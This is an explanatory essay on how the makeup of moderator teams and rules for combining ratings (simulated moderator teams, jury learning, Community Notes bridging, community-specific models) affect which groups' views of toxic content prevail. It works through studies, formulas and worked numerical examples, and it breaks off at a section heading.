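If a subreddit replaced half of its male moderators with women, the new team would probably remove different comments. Testing this on a real forum is difficult because the old and new teams would see different comments, so Chen and Lee simulated it. They started with comments that several people had already judged and assembled imaginary moderator teams from those people. For each group, they then calculated what share of the comments that group finds toxic would have been removed by the teams.

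The judgments came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), which used comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Americans on Mechanical Turk received $1 for judging a set of 20 comments, shown without the surrounding conversation. They rated how toxic they personally found each comment, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and said whether it should be allowed online or removed, or whether that depended on the context. About five people judged each comment.

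Chen and Lee excluded nonbinary people, who were too few to simulate, and people who had not given their race, education, age or sexual orientation. This left 16,221 respondents, 102,463 comments and 501,540 ratings. They counted only the answer "should be removed" (15% of ratings) as a removal. Another 27% of ratings were "it depends".

### Who wants comments removed

Chen and Lee compared people who had judged the same comment, controlling for age, education and politics. Only comments that people disagreed about can contribute to this comparison, so the removal rates are well above 15%. Women wanted a comment removed 33% of the time and men 30%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents wanted removal 33% of the time, compared with 31% for everyone else.

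Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents were more likely than white respondents to want a comment removed. The paper's text gives 39% for Asian, 35% for Black and 33% for Hispanic respondents. But the first two figures are probably swapped, because the regression behind them has a larger coefficient for Black respondents (0.47) than for Asian respondents (0.29).

Groups that rate comments as more toxic are not always more likely to want them removed. Women rated the comments very slightly less toxic than men. LGB respondents rated them 0.28 points more toxic than other people but were only a little more likely to want them removed. This mismatch is greatest for the comments rated most toxic. Among people who rated a comment 4, the regressions imply that the odds of wanting it removed were about 0.3 times as high for LGB respondents as for others, about 0.4 times as high for Black respondents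 as for white ones, and about twice as high for women as for men.

The simulated teams act on people's removal decisions, but the results depend on their toxicity ratings. Even a team made up only of LGB moderators would leave up many comments that LGB respondents consider extremely toxic.

### How the simulation works

Each run of the simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a team of 20 people from the respondents, with a chosen demographic makeup.
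2. Collect every comment that at least one member of the team rated.
3. For each comment, pick one of the members who rated it at random, and remove the comment if that person had said it should be removed.
4. Average each group's toxicity ratings for the collected comments before and after the removals.

Chen and Lee repeated this 2,000 times for each team makeup, using a new team each time, and averaged the results. Letting one person decide reasonably approximates Reddit, where Alipour and colleagues found that moderators or bots took opposing actions in only about one case in seven.

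The outcome is the relative toxicity reduction, which Chen and Lee call protection:

relative toxicity reduction = (average before − average after) / average before

Suppose women's average ratings of four comments are 4, 2, 1 and 1, while men's are 1, 2, 2 and 3. Both sets average 2. If the team removes the first comment, women's average for the other three falls to 1.33, so their protection is 33%. Men's average rises to 2.33, so their protection is −17%, even though they have one fewer toxic comment to read. A group's protection therefore depends on whether the team removes comments that the group finds worse than average. Removing comments at random would give every group a protection of about zero.

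Chen and Lee controlled the makeup of the teams with raking, which reweights people until their weighted totals match a target population. Pew Research Center describes it as the most common weighting method in opinion polling. For a team resembling Reddit's moderators, the targets came from a published survey of 595 moderators, of whom 76% were men and 51% had at least a bachelor's degree.

Suppose that of 100 respondents, 46 are men and 59 have degrees. Raking adjusts the weights to match the target for gender, then the target for education. Adjusting for education shifts the gender balance again, so the process repeats until both are close enough to their targets.

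| | Start | Match gender | Match education | Match gender again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a degree | 30 | 49.6 | 40.5 | 41.0 |
| Men without | 16 | 26.4 | 34.5 | 35.0 |
| Women with a degree | 29 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Women without | 25 | 11.1 | 14.5 | 13.9 |
| **Total men** | 46 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| **Total with a degree** | 59 | 62.5 | 51.0 | 51.1 |

The 16 men without degrees now count as 35 people, or 2.2 each, while each woman with a degree counts as 0.35, so the simulation is about six times as likely to draw any one of these men as any one of these women. Raking needs only the total for each characteristic, so Chen and Lee did not have to know how many of Reddit's male moderators have degrees. They capped the weights at 10 to stop a few unusual respondents from dominating the teams.

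### Protection under different teams

As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. The Reddit-like team favoured men, while a nationally representative team favoured women.

| Team | Women's protection | Men's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nationally representative (45% men) | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Reddit-like (76% men) | 12.1% | 15.0% |

Men's protection is almost the same under both teams. When Chen and Lee had a majority of five moderators decide each comment, switching to the Reddit-like team lowered women's protection by 5.0 points and men's by 0.8. A mostly male team seems to remove less of what women find toxic without removing more of what men find toxic.

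Chen and Lee also simulated teams resembling people who said they had moderated content online, and people who had not. Black users were the least protected racial group under all four teams, with reductions of 10.6% to 13.5%. LGB users had reductions of 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. LGB users were protected equally only when LGB moderators made up about 40% of the team. LGB people made up 6% of the survey Chen and Lee used to represent the American population.

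A group can be a small minority of the moderator team without being less protected. Asian users had slightly more protection than white users even when only 10% of the team was Asian. A minority is less protected only if the comments it finds toxic also differ from those other people want removed.

### Why a proportional share is not enough

A minority with a proportional share of a moderator team makes only that share of the decisions but is affected by all of them. Suppose each moderator's decisions reduce the toxicity perceived by the moderator's own group by 30%, and that perceived by the other group by 10%. If one moderator decides each comment, the toxicity a group perceives falls by roughly 10% plus 20 percentage points times the group's share of the team. A group with 6% of the seats gets a reduction of about 11%, while the other group gets about 29%. The two groups are equally protected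 only when each has half the seats. By this standard, it is not surprising that the threshold for LGB users is as high as 40%.

Majority voting usually makes things worse for the minority. If Black moderators are 15% of a large pool, they decide 15% of comments under the one-moderator rule, but they form a majority on only 2.7% of randomly drawn panels of five. LGB moderators, at 6% of the pool, form a majority on 0.2%. Moderators from a minority can still decide the result when the other panel members are divided, but larger panels increasingly follow the pool's average inclination, as in the earlier example of two groups that would remove a comment 30% and 80% of the time.

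To simulate panels, Chen and Lee needed decisions on comments that most members had never rated. They trained a model to estimate these decisions from the comment's text and the member's other judgments and demographics. When five members decided by majority vote, LGB users remained less protected than others until about 70% of the team was LGB, and Black users remained less protected than white users until about 60% was Black.

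For other rules, Chen and Lee report the protection gap when a group makes up 10% of the team and when it makes up 90%. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives a rough estimate of where the gap closes. The estimates for a majority of five are 6 or 7 points too low, but they are useful for comparing the rules.

| A comment is removed if | LGB share needed | Black share needed |
|---|---|---|
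| Any one of five moderators objects | 44% | 39% |
| The one assigned moderator objects | 54% | 48% |
| At least 3 of 5 object | 64% | 53% |
| At least 11 of 20 object | 73% | 59% |

Letting any one of five moderators remove a comment widens the gap between minorities and other users when few moderators are from the minority, although it lowers the share of moderators they need to close that gap. Across the four realistic teams, LGB users trailed others by 7.6 to 15.6 points under this rule, compared with 3.9 to 6.4 points when one moderator decided. Most moderators are still from the majority, so the rule mainly gives more weight to the majority's objections.

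Political theorists are familiar with the weakness of minorities under majority rule. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that majoritarianism conflicts with political equality and cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. Saunders, in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, calls it democratic and egalitarian to let one randomly selected vote decide the outcome. Chen and Lee's one-moderator rule works the same way. Its drawback for a forum is that identical comments can be treated differently depending on which moderator judges them.

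*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies rules for making a long series of decisions so that a group with α% of the voters controls about α% of the decisions. Such rules would give minorities more influence than repeated majority votes, but in the example above, a group that controlled 6% of the decisions would still get only 11% protection.

How much a minority loses also depends on how far it disagrees with the majority. In a simulation with two groups of voters, *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) found that the voting rule made little difference when the groups' preferences were similar or unrelated. As the preferences became directly opposed, rules such as averaging left the minority with almost nothing. In Chen and Lee's data, the groups' overall removal rates differ by only a few percentage points, so the harm from majority voting probably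 comes mainly from a limited set of comments on which the groups strongly disagree.

### When the moderator also supplies the group's rating

Some of the apparent in-group protection may come from how the simulation measures toxicity. A group's rating of a comment is the average from its members who judged it, and for small groups that is often one person. Only 12% of the comments have a rating from a Hispanic respondent, and 0.8% have two or more. For Black respondents, the figures are 48% and 12%. If a Hispanic team member decides whether to remove a comment, their own rating is nearly always the only Hispanic rating of that comment. People are more likely to remove what they find toxic, so Hispanic users will seem well protected even if other Hispanic people would have disagreed.

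The same pattern could appear even if the groups were meaningless. Suppose five people judge each comment, and one of them is labelled B at random while the other four are labelled A. Each person independently gives a quarter of comments a toxicity rating of 4 and the rest 0, and wants the comments they rated 4 removed. Both groups' ratings average 1 before moderation.

If the B member decides, every comment that B found toxic is removed, so B's protection is 100% and A's is zero. If an A member decides, that person rates all the remaining comments 0, while the other three A members' ratings still average 1. A's average therefore falls from 1 to 0.75, a protection of 25%, and B's protection is zero. Even though the group labels mean nothing, a team drawn mostly from A would seem to neglect B.

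This overlap probably explains much of the gap in Hispanic users' protection, which was 26.6% under the nationally representative team but only about 15% under the Reddit-like team and the team with moderation experience. A representative team of 20 has two or three Hispanic members, who would have rated about 80 comments. The other members would have rated about 530, and Hispanic people would also have rated at most about 65 of these. Hispanic moderators would therefore have decided more than half of the comments used to measure Hispanic protection, and most of those comments had no other Hispanic rater.

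Estimated decisions break most of these links because most moderators then judge comments they never rated. With one moderator per comment, the Hispanic loss shrank from more than 11 points to 4.0 under the Reddit-like team and 3.3 under the experienced one. The share of LGB moderators needed for equal protection rose from about 40% to more than 50%.

The overlap does not explain everything. In the example with random labels, B catches up once it makes up 20% of the team, well below the threshold for LGB users. Chen and Lee also found that Black and LGB users were still the least protected when they used estimated decisions. But they had adjusted the estimates to match how each group's recorded removals varied with its recorded ratings, which may have brought back some of the overlap. A cleaner test would leave the deciding moderator's own rating out of the group's average. Researchers could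 also randomly shuffle the identity labels and see how much in-group protection remains.

### From paid raters to real moderators

Raking can match a team to Reddit's moderators by age, gender and education, but its members are still Mechanical Turk workers. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* tested adjustments on more than 30,000 interviews with people who had volunteered for online surveys, and even the best removed about 30% of the bias. Samples of 8,000 were hardly more accurate than samples of 2,000. Adding political variables helped more than using sophisticated statistical methods.

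Chen and Lee did not match their simulated teams on politics, although conservatives' odds of wanting a comment removed were about 1.3 times liberals'. American Reddit users lean Democratic, so if Reddit's moderators do too, teams matched on politics might remove even fewer comments than the ones Chen and Lee simulated.

Some answers may not be genuine. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* warns that people who rush through paid surveys are especially likely to claim to be young or Hispanic. Kumar and colleagues screened workers by their approval ratings and included an attention check. But Chen and Lee had only 462 Hispanic respondents, so a few dozen careless ones could noticeably change that group's results.

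The comments are not typical either. Kumar and colleagues deliberately oversampled comments that people were likely to disagree about, using scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Half of the comments scored between 0.5 and 0.8, where pilot participants had disagreed most. Only 15% came from Reddit. Contested comments help show whether a team's makeup matters, but they exaggerate its effect on an ordinary forum, where most comments are harmless.

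The race and sexual orientation of Reddit's moderators are unknown, so the racial makeup of the Reddit-like team depends on who signed up for Mechanical Turk. The result for women is therefore better evidence about Reddit than the results for Black or LGB users. The published confidence intervals don't reflect any of these problems, because they cover only random variation between simulation runs. Running 100 times as many simulations would make the intervals about ten times narrower, even with the same respondents.

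People in the same demographic group also disagree a lot. When Kumar and colleagues chose a separate Perspective cutoff for each person, average accuracy rose from 37% to 68%, while choosing one for each demographic group raised it to at most 44%. The 68% figure is probably too high, since they seem to have chosen and tested each person's cutoff on the same small set of comments.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) reports a stricter test using 5,002 people from the same dataset. Its model learned from each person's past ratings. Adding gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the model's predictions, and real groups worked no better than randomly shuffled ones. The study did not test race. Small average differences between groups can still matter over thousands of decisions, but a forum that wants moderators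 to notice what Black users find toxic should also test how candidates judge such comments. Chen and Lee suggest jury learning, which lets a developer specify whose judgments a classifier should reflect.

Finally, the measure of protection leaves out the people whose comments the team removes. A team that deleted everything except one comment that everybody considered harmless would score 100% for every group. Some people would object to far milder moderation, since 30% of Kumar and colleagues' participants never chose to remove a comment. Stricter moderation may also harm the groups it is supposed to protect. Raters often mistake African American English for abuse, so a stricter team could protect Black readers from more toxic comments while removing more of what Black users write. The simulation doesn't measure this trade-off because it compares groups of readers, not writers.

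## Choosing whose judgments count: jury learning and Community Notes

A developer who can't recruit different moderators can still combine the existing judgments differently. In jury learning, the developer decides what kinds of people should sit on a jury, and a model predicts how they would vote. Community Notes, which the social network X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts, gives extra weight to agreement between people who usually disagree.

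### How jury learning works

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, which Chen and Lee also used to simulate moderator teams. An ordinary classifier trained on these ratings makes one prediction per comment, which tends to reflect the largest group's view. Gordon and colleagues' model instead predicts how each of about 17,000 raters would score a comment, even one none of them has seen.

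The method predicts a person's rating of a comment much as a streaming service predicts who will like a film. The model represents the comment, the rater and the rater's demographic groups as lists of numbers. A language model trained on tweets produces the numbers for the comment. The numbers for a group draw on the ratings of everyone in it, which helps because most raters judged only about 20 comments. The rater's own numbers capture how that person differs from their groups. A final network combines all three into a predicted toxicity rating from 0 to 4.

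The system then reaches a decision in four steps:

1. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually 12, by naming individual raters or characteristics such as "Black woman" or "conservative".
2. The program randomly draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them.
3. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median of their averages.
4. If the median is at least 1 ("slightly toxic"), the comment counts as toxic.

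Averaging gives weight to strong objections. If three of 12 jurors would rate a comment 4 and the other nine would rate it 0, the average is 1, so the jury finds the comment toxic. In a simple vote, the objectors would lose nine to three.

The allocation of seats can also decide the verdict. Suppose members of a small group would rate a comment 2.4 on average and everyone else would rate it 0.6. If the group has one of the 12 seats, the jury's average is (2.4 + 11 × 0.6) / 12 = 0.75. Two seats raise it to 0.90 and three to 1.05, which is enough to label the comment toxic. The software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so developers can see how much the verdict depends on a few seats. They can also vary the jury by subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

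### How well it predicts, and what moderators did with it

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 new comments. The table shows how far, on average, its predictions were from each rater's actual score.

| Raters | Ordinary classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |
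| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |

Predictions improved most for Black raters, and the differences in accuracy between groups nearly disappeared. An error of 0.6 is still large when the cutoff for toxicity is 1, but errors partly cancel out when several jurors' predicted ratings are averaged. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, the model missed the average rating by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

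The researchers then asked 18 volunteer and other community moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social network. In the 16 juries they could analyse, non-white people made up 2.9 times the share they had in the original data, and non-binary people 31.5 times. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The reversals were concentrated among contested comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments where the decision was reversed, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

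The moderators' choice of jurors probably doesn't account for all of the 13.6% of decisions that changed, because the comparison also switched to a more accurate model. Jury learning was better even at predicting the original raters' verdicts, so some decisions would have changed even if the same people had been represented. A cleaner test would run jury learning twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that match the original data.

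### Can a seat represent a group?

Filling jury seats by race or gender risks the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what an individual thinks from a group's average. Gordon and colleagues reply that they model individuals. When they removed the raters' identities and left only their groups, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81. Group information had therefore reduced the ordinary classifier's error by 0.09, and individual identities reduced it by a further 0.20. This is compatible with Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics added no significant benefit to a model that already included individual raters' identities. Group membership is a weak clue to a person's judgments and matters most when little else is known about them.

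However, the final verdict loses much of this individual detail. It is the median of 100 randomly drawn juries, which will usually be close to the average of the chosen groups' typical ratings, weighted by each group's number of seats. A Black juror who disagrees with most other Black raters may change one jury's verdict but will barely affect the median. The interface does show how often juries with the same makeup disagree and where each juror stands within the group. A developer can use that information, but a filter that removes comments automatically acts only on the median.

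*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement between raters, found that the most successful models use partial pooling. These models estimate each rater's tendencies separately but borrow information from similar raters, especially when someone has given few ratings. Jury learning does this through its group numbers. Borrowing makes small groups easier to model, but it can replace their views with a stereotype. Xu and Jurgens warn that models meant to amplify minority perspectives can misrepresent them when data is sparse or demographic categories are coarse.

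Modelling people individually has a limit too, since some of their disagreement is noise. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. A model that reproduces every difference between raters may reproduce their fatigue or confusion along with their values.

### Groups with few raters

The data had too few non-binary raters for Chen and Lee to simulate them, yet the moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study greatly increased non-binary jurors' share of the seats. The program would have to draw the same few people repeatedly, so any peculiarity in their ratings would affect many decisions. Combining characteristics makes the groups even smaller. For example, only 54 raters in the test data were conservative Hispanic men.

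Gordon and colleagues' interface blocks any group with too few raters and prompts the developer to collect more data. In their analysis of the moderators' juries, they dropped about 4% of the requested seats for this reason. This is better than inventing jurors, but the smallest groups may have no seat at all. A new aggregation rule can't fix this because it can only reweight judgments that have already been collected.

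Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tried two remedies. One is a model made up of several smaller networks, called experts, which uses the rater's characteristics to help choose which experts make a prediction. It beat jury learning for every demographic group on the data that Gordon and colleagues had used. Jury learning did much worse on that dataset than on the other four, where it was often second best. One possible reason is that only 40% of the raters overlapped between the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets, so jury learning could make less use of what it had learned about individual raters.

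The second remedy was to have language models generate the missing ratings by role-playing people with given characteristics. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, differed from human toxicity ratings by 0.93 points on average, compared with 1.05 points for always predicting the average rating. On politeness and on doctors' communication with patients, it did worse than predicting the average. Newer models may be more accurate, but adding generated ratings to the training data had no consistent benefit. Xu and colleagues advise against ever substituting generated ratings for the judgments of real, diverse people.

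### Who picks the jury?

Jury learning gives the developer a lot of power. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They reply that every classifier already has an implicit jury, made up of whoever labelled the data, and that an explicit one is easier to criticise. They recommend publishing the jury's makeup and letting outsiders test alternatives. People could then challenge the exclusion of certain jurors, as lawyers can in American courts.

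This makes a biased choice easier to detect, but it doesn't establish which choice is fair. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and 10 of the 16 prioritized groups targeted by the sample comments. These aims can conflict, since equal representation might require four seats for a group a comment targets and eight for everyone else, or one seat for each of 12 groups. The moderators were also allocating seats largely on behalf of people who had no part in the decision. Of the 18 recruited, 12 were white, two were Asian, three were multiracial and one did not say.

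Xu and Jurgens find the same gap across the field, where researchers usually report how a model's errors differ between groups without saying what outcome would be fair. Gordon and colleagues' accuracy figures are useful descriptions of this kind. They show that the model predicts Black and white raters' judgments about equally well, but a forum can't use them to decide how many jury seats either group should have.

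### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings instead of assigning jury seats. Volunteers, called contributors, write notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors need a verified phone number, at least six months of activity on X and no record of rule violations. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

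Contributors often rate along party lines. An earlier version of the same history, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), cites research in which they tended to rate notes by people who shared their politics as helpful. If X simply averaged the ratings, the larger side could publish its own notes and block its opponents'. X therefore uses what researchers call a bridging algorithm, which predicts every rating with this formula:

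predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The four terms mean the following:

- μ is the overall average tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- i_u is the rater's generosity, since some people like most notes.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms.
- f_u × f_n measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. It is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

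The algorithm chooses the values that best reproduce the ratings, without labels for who is liberal or conservative, so people who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X gives each person and note only one such number, which places them on one side or the other of a single main division.

X's core rule shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40, a threshold that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still reported in November 2026. Notes below a negative cutoff count as not helpful. The same study gives this cutoff as −0.08, while *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives −0.05. Notes in between are marked "needs more ratings" and stay hidden. X publishes the code and data, so outsiders can check the results, and *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of the statuses.

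### Two notes with the same average

Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes. Eighty belong to camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 to camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. For simplicity, assume that μ + i_u = 0.3 for everyone.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A members who rate it helpful | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Camp B members who rate it helpful | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.80 |
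| Note's viewpoint, f_n | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, i_n | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For note 1, the formula has to produce 1 for camp A and 0 for camp B, so 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0. Solving these gives i_n = 0.20 and f_n = 0.50. The algorithm attributes much of the note's popularity to camp A's liking for its viewpoint. For note 2, both camps average 0.8, so the viewpoint term is zero and i_n is 0.50.

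In this example, i_n depends on the average of the two camps' averages, regardless of how many people are in each, so the rule removes the larger camp's advantage. A note reaches 0.40 if the camps' averages add up to at least 1.4, which does not require a majority in both. Unanimous support in one camp and 40% support in the other would be enough.

The real algorithm also penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that this has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. Suppose a note's ratings are 0.6 higher on average than the other terms predict. Its i_n is roughly 0.32 after ten ratings (0.6 × 10 / 19) and 0.41 after 20 (0.6 × 20 / 29). Most proposed notes never appear, and a good note on an obscure post may never attract enough raters to cross the threshold. In the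 two-note example, the penalties would reduce i_n to about 0.18 and 0.44, but the outcome would be the same.

### Does it work?

When X does show a note, fewer people seem to see the misleading post afterwards, compared with estimates of its spread without one. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, cites research suggesting that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. But it points out that bridging can't correct bias by omission, because the algorithm has little to select from when contributors rarely write notes about a subject.

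Organised groups may also influence the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and gained "helpful" status within about three hours. The account that made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day the note lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused this, but the journalists found at least 20 other cases of that channel or another making similar appeals. In principle, the viewpoint term should absorb much of the effect of a campaign by one camp, but a note only slightly above the threshold could still fall below it.

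The system may also discourage dissent. *Auditing the Auditors* notes that rating a note helpful can count against contributors if the algorithm later classifies the note as not helpful. The penalty deters careless rating, but it also gives contributors a reason to predict the result instead of reporting their own opinion. If people with unusual views lose influence or leave, later ratings will make agreement look broader than it is.

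Eight AI bots now write half of X's notes, according to an Indicator report linked from its *AI Community Notes tracker*. More writers could reduce the problem of omission, but their notes still depend on contributors' ratings. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, explains that the company also uses notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, instead of outside fact-checking organisations.

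### When the question is what is appropriate

Agreement between political opponents is good evidence that a correction is accurate, because they rarely have the same reason to accept a false claim. It is less useful for deciding whether a comment is offensive. People who aren't the target of an insult may not notice it or may not mind it, so their failure to object is weak evidence that those who do object are mistaken.

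Suppose a forum used X's formula to decide on removals, with "remove" counting as 1 and "keep" as 0. A comment insults a group that makes up 10% of the raters. In that group, 90% want it removed, compared with 20% of the other raters. If the group's members are spread evenly across the two political camps, both camps average 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. With the same starting value of 0.3 as before, i_n is −0.03, far below the threshold. The viewpoint term is zero because the disagreement does not follow the division between the camps. The algorithm would treat the group's shared objection as unexplained noise.

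Even a better measure of viewpoint might not help. If the main division on the forum separated this group from everyone else, the two sides' averages would be 0.9 and 0.2, and i_n would be 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.25. The comment would still stay up, even though the rule would give a tenth of the raters as much weight as the other nine-tenths.

The result also depends on which action needs agreement. Not showing a note leaves a post as it was, so X's high threshold mainly risks omitting useful corrections. On a forum, a high threshold for removal favours people who post insults. Requiring agreement to keep a comment would protect the targeted group better, but it would also let either political camp suppress criticism it disliked. Choosing the default is a normative decision that can't be made from ratings alone.

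With jury learning, the group's complaint can affect the outcome if the developer gives the group enough seats. But someone must first decide that the group deserves more than its share of seats on this subject. With bridging, the developer doesn't have to make that decision, because the method treats the largest division in the ratings as the one that matters. This suits political disputes better than complaints from a small minority.

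### Which decision-makers the public accepts

People who lose a moderation dispute are more likely to accept the decision if they think the right body made it. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) showed American Facebook users contentious posts with randomly assigned decisions, each attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about matters such as trust and fairness, for a total score from 5 to 25.

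Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, although the researchers had expected juries to score highest. Agreement with the decision mattered more, since each additional point of agreement raised the score by about 1.9. Of the participants, 41% named the expert panel as the most trustworthy process, but 51% named the algorithm as the most impartial. The final sample had only 93 people, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences between processes.

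Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, tested more kinds of jury on 3,000 Americans. They asked participants to imagine disagreeing with the decision, which is when legitimacy matters most. The table gives the estimated rating out of 7 for the basic version of each body. The basic juries had three members who did not discuss the case, and the lay jurors needed no qualifications.

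| Who decides whether content is harmfully misleading | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.6 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.4 |
| Users of the platform | 3.2 |
| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

Lay juries were more acceptable when they had 30 members, jurors had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and they could discuss the case. Increasing the size to 3,000 did not make them more acceptable. A nationally representative jury with all three features scored 4.2, level with subject experts who did not confer. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the reverse.

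These results favour representative juries over unselected groups of users, whose judgments are closer to what Reddit votes record. They also suggest that jury learning might not have the legitimacy of a real jury, because its simulated jurors never discuss a case and people may see the whole system as an algorithm. Martel and colleagues suggest using well-designed juries to set the standards for training and evaluating algorithms, which might give the algorithms some of the juries' legitimacy.

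The evidence is less direct for questions of appropriateness. Martel and colleagues asked only about misleading content, where expertise has an obvious role, and Pan and colleagues excluded community moderation because its norms are local. Members of a support forum might well trust their own moderators more than outside experts. Most of the moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study designed juries that give extra seats to the people a comment targets, but neither experiment tested such a jury, so it is unclear whether the public would accept one.

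## Models fitted to one community at a time

A model trained on pooled votes can apply one forum's preference for personal stories to another forum that dislikes them, so several research groups have proposed learning each community's norms separately. Communities do seem to differ in what they value. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, asked 2,769 Reddit users to rank nine values by their importance to the subreddits they belonged to. Safety, meaning the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour, came first in 171 subreddits and last in 176, although many of these rankings probably rest on one or two responses.

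The simplest way to fit a model to a community is to give it the community's name. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, put the subreddit's name in front of each question during training. They built 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits, using rules similar to those of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset but looking for subreddits that discuss similar subjects with different values. Adding the name raised a reward model's accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Human raters noticed a larger difference between chatbots trained with and without names. They thought the answer from the chatbot trained with names would get more upvotes in 46.5% of comparisons, against 37.1% for the other, and called the rest ties. For r/Conservative, the figures were 50.6% and 27.6%, which suggests that a generic model fits some communities much worse than others.

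### Density in place of votes

Many forums have too few votes to train a model this way, and some have none. Paying outsiders to judge replies in a support group for people with eating disorders could misrepresent the members, and asking members to do it could distress them. Gerard and Volkova therefore proposed density-guided response optimization (DGRO), which learns from the replies a community has accepted and needs no record of which ones it preferred.

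1. A program converts every past post and accepted reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For a new post, the program finds the 150 most similar past posts and collects the replies to them.
3. It measures how densely those replies cluster around each candidate reply.
4. It treats the candidate in the denser spot as the better one, and the developer trains a language model on the resulting pairs.

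In symbols, the density around a candidate x, for a post h in community c, is:

log p(x | h, c) = log [(1/k) × Σ K(x, xⱼ)] + constant

Here x₁ to x_k are the embeddings of the k accepted replies to similar posts. The kernel K(x, xⱼ) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) measures closeness, where d is the distance between two embeddings and σ sets how quickly K falls as d grows. K is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones. A candidate's density is its average closeness to the replies the community accepted on similar posts.

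Gerard and Volkova first tested the idea on seven subreddits where votes were available. The table shows how often each method picked the reply that voters preferred.

| Subreddit | Density, all posts | Density, similar posts | Model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
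| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |

Ranking by density among similar posts matched voters' choices 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for the model trained on votes. The gap is 16 points on r/asksocialscience and only 2 on r/askhistorians, but the r/askhistorians result comes from 164 test pairs and could easily be off by 7 points in either direction.

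In this test, the pool of past replies included both those voters had preferred and those they had not, so density could measure only how typical a reply was. Gerard and Volkova found that typical replies tend to win votes, and that this held more often when voters had a clear favourite. However, a reply can be typical without being the one members like best.

### Eating-disorder and conflict forums

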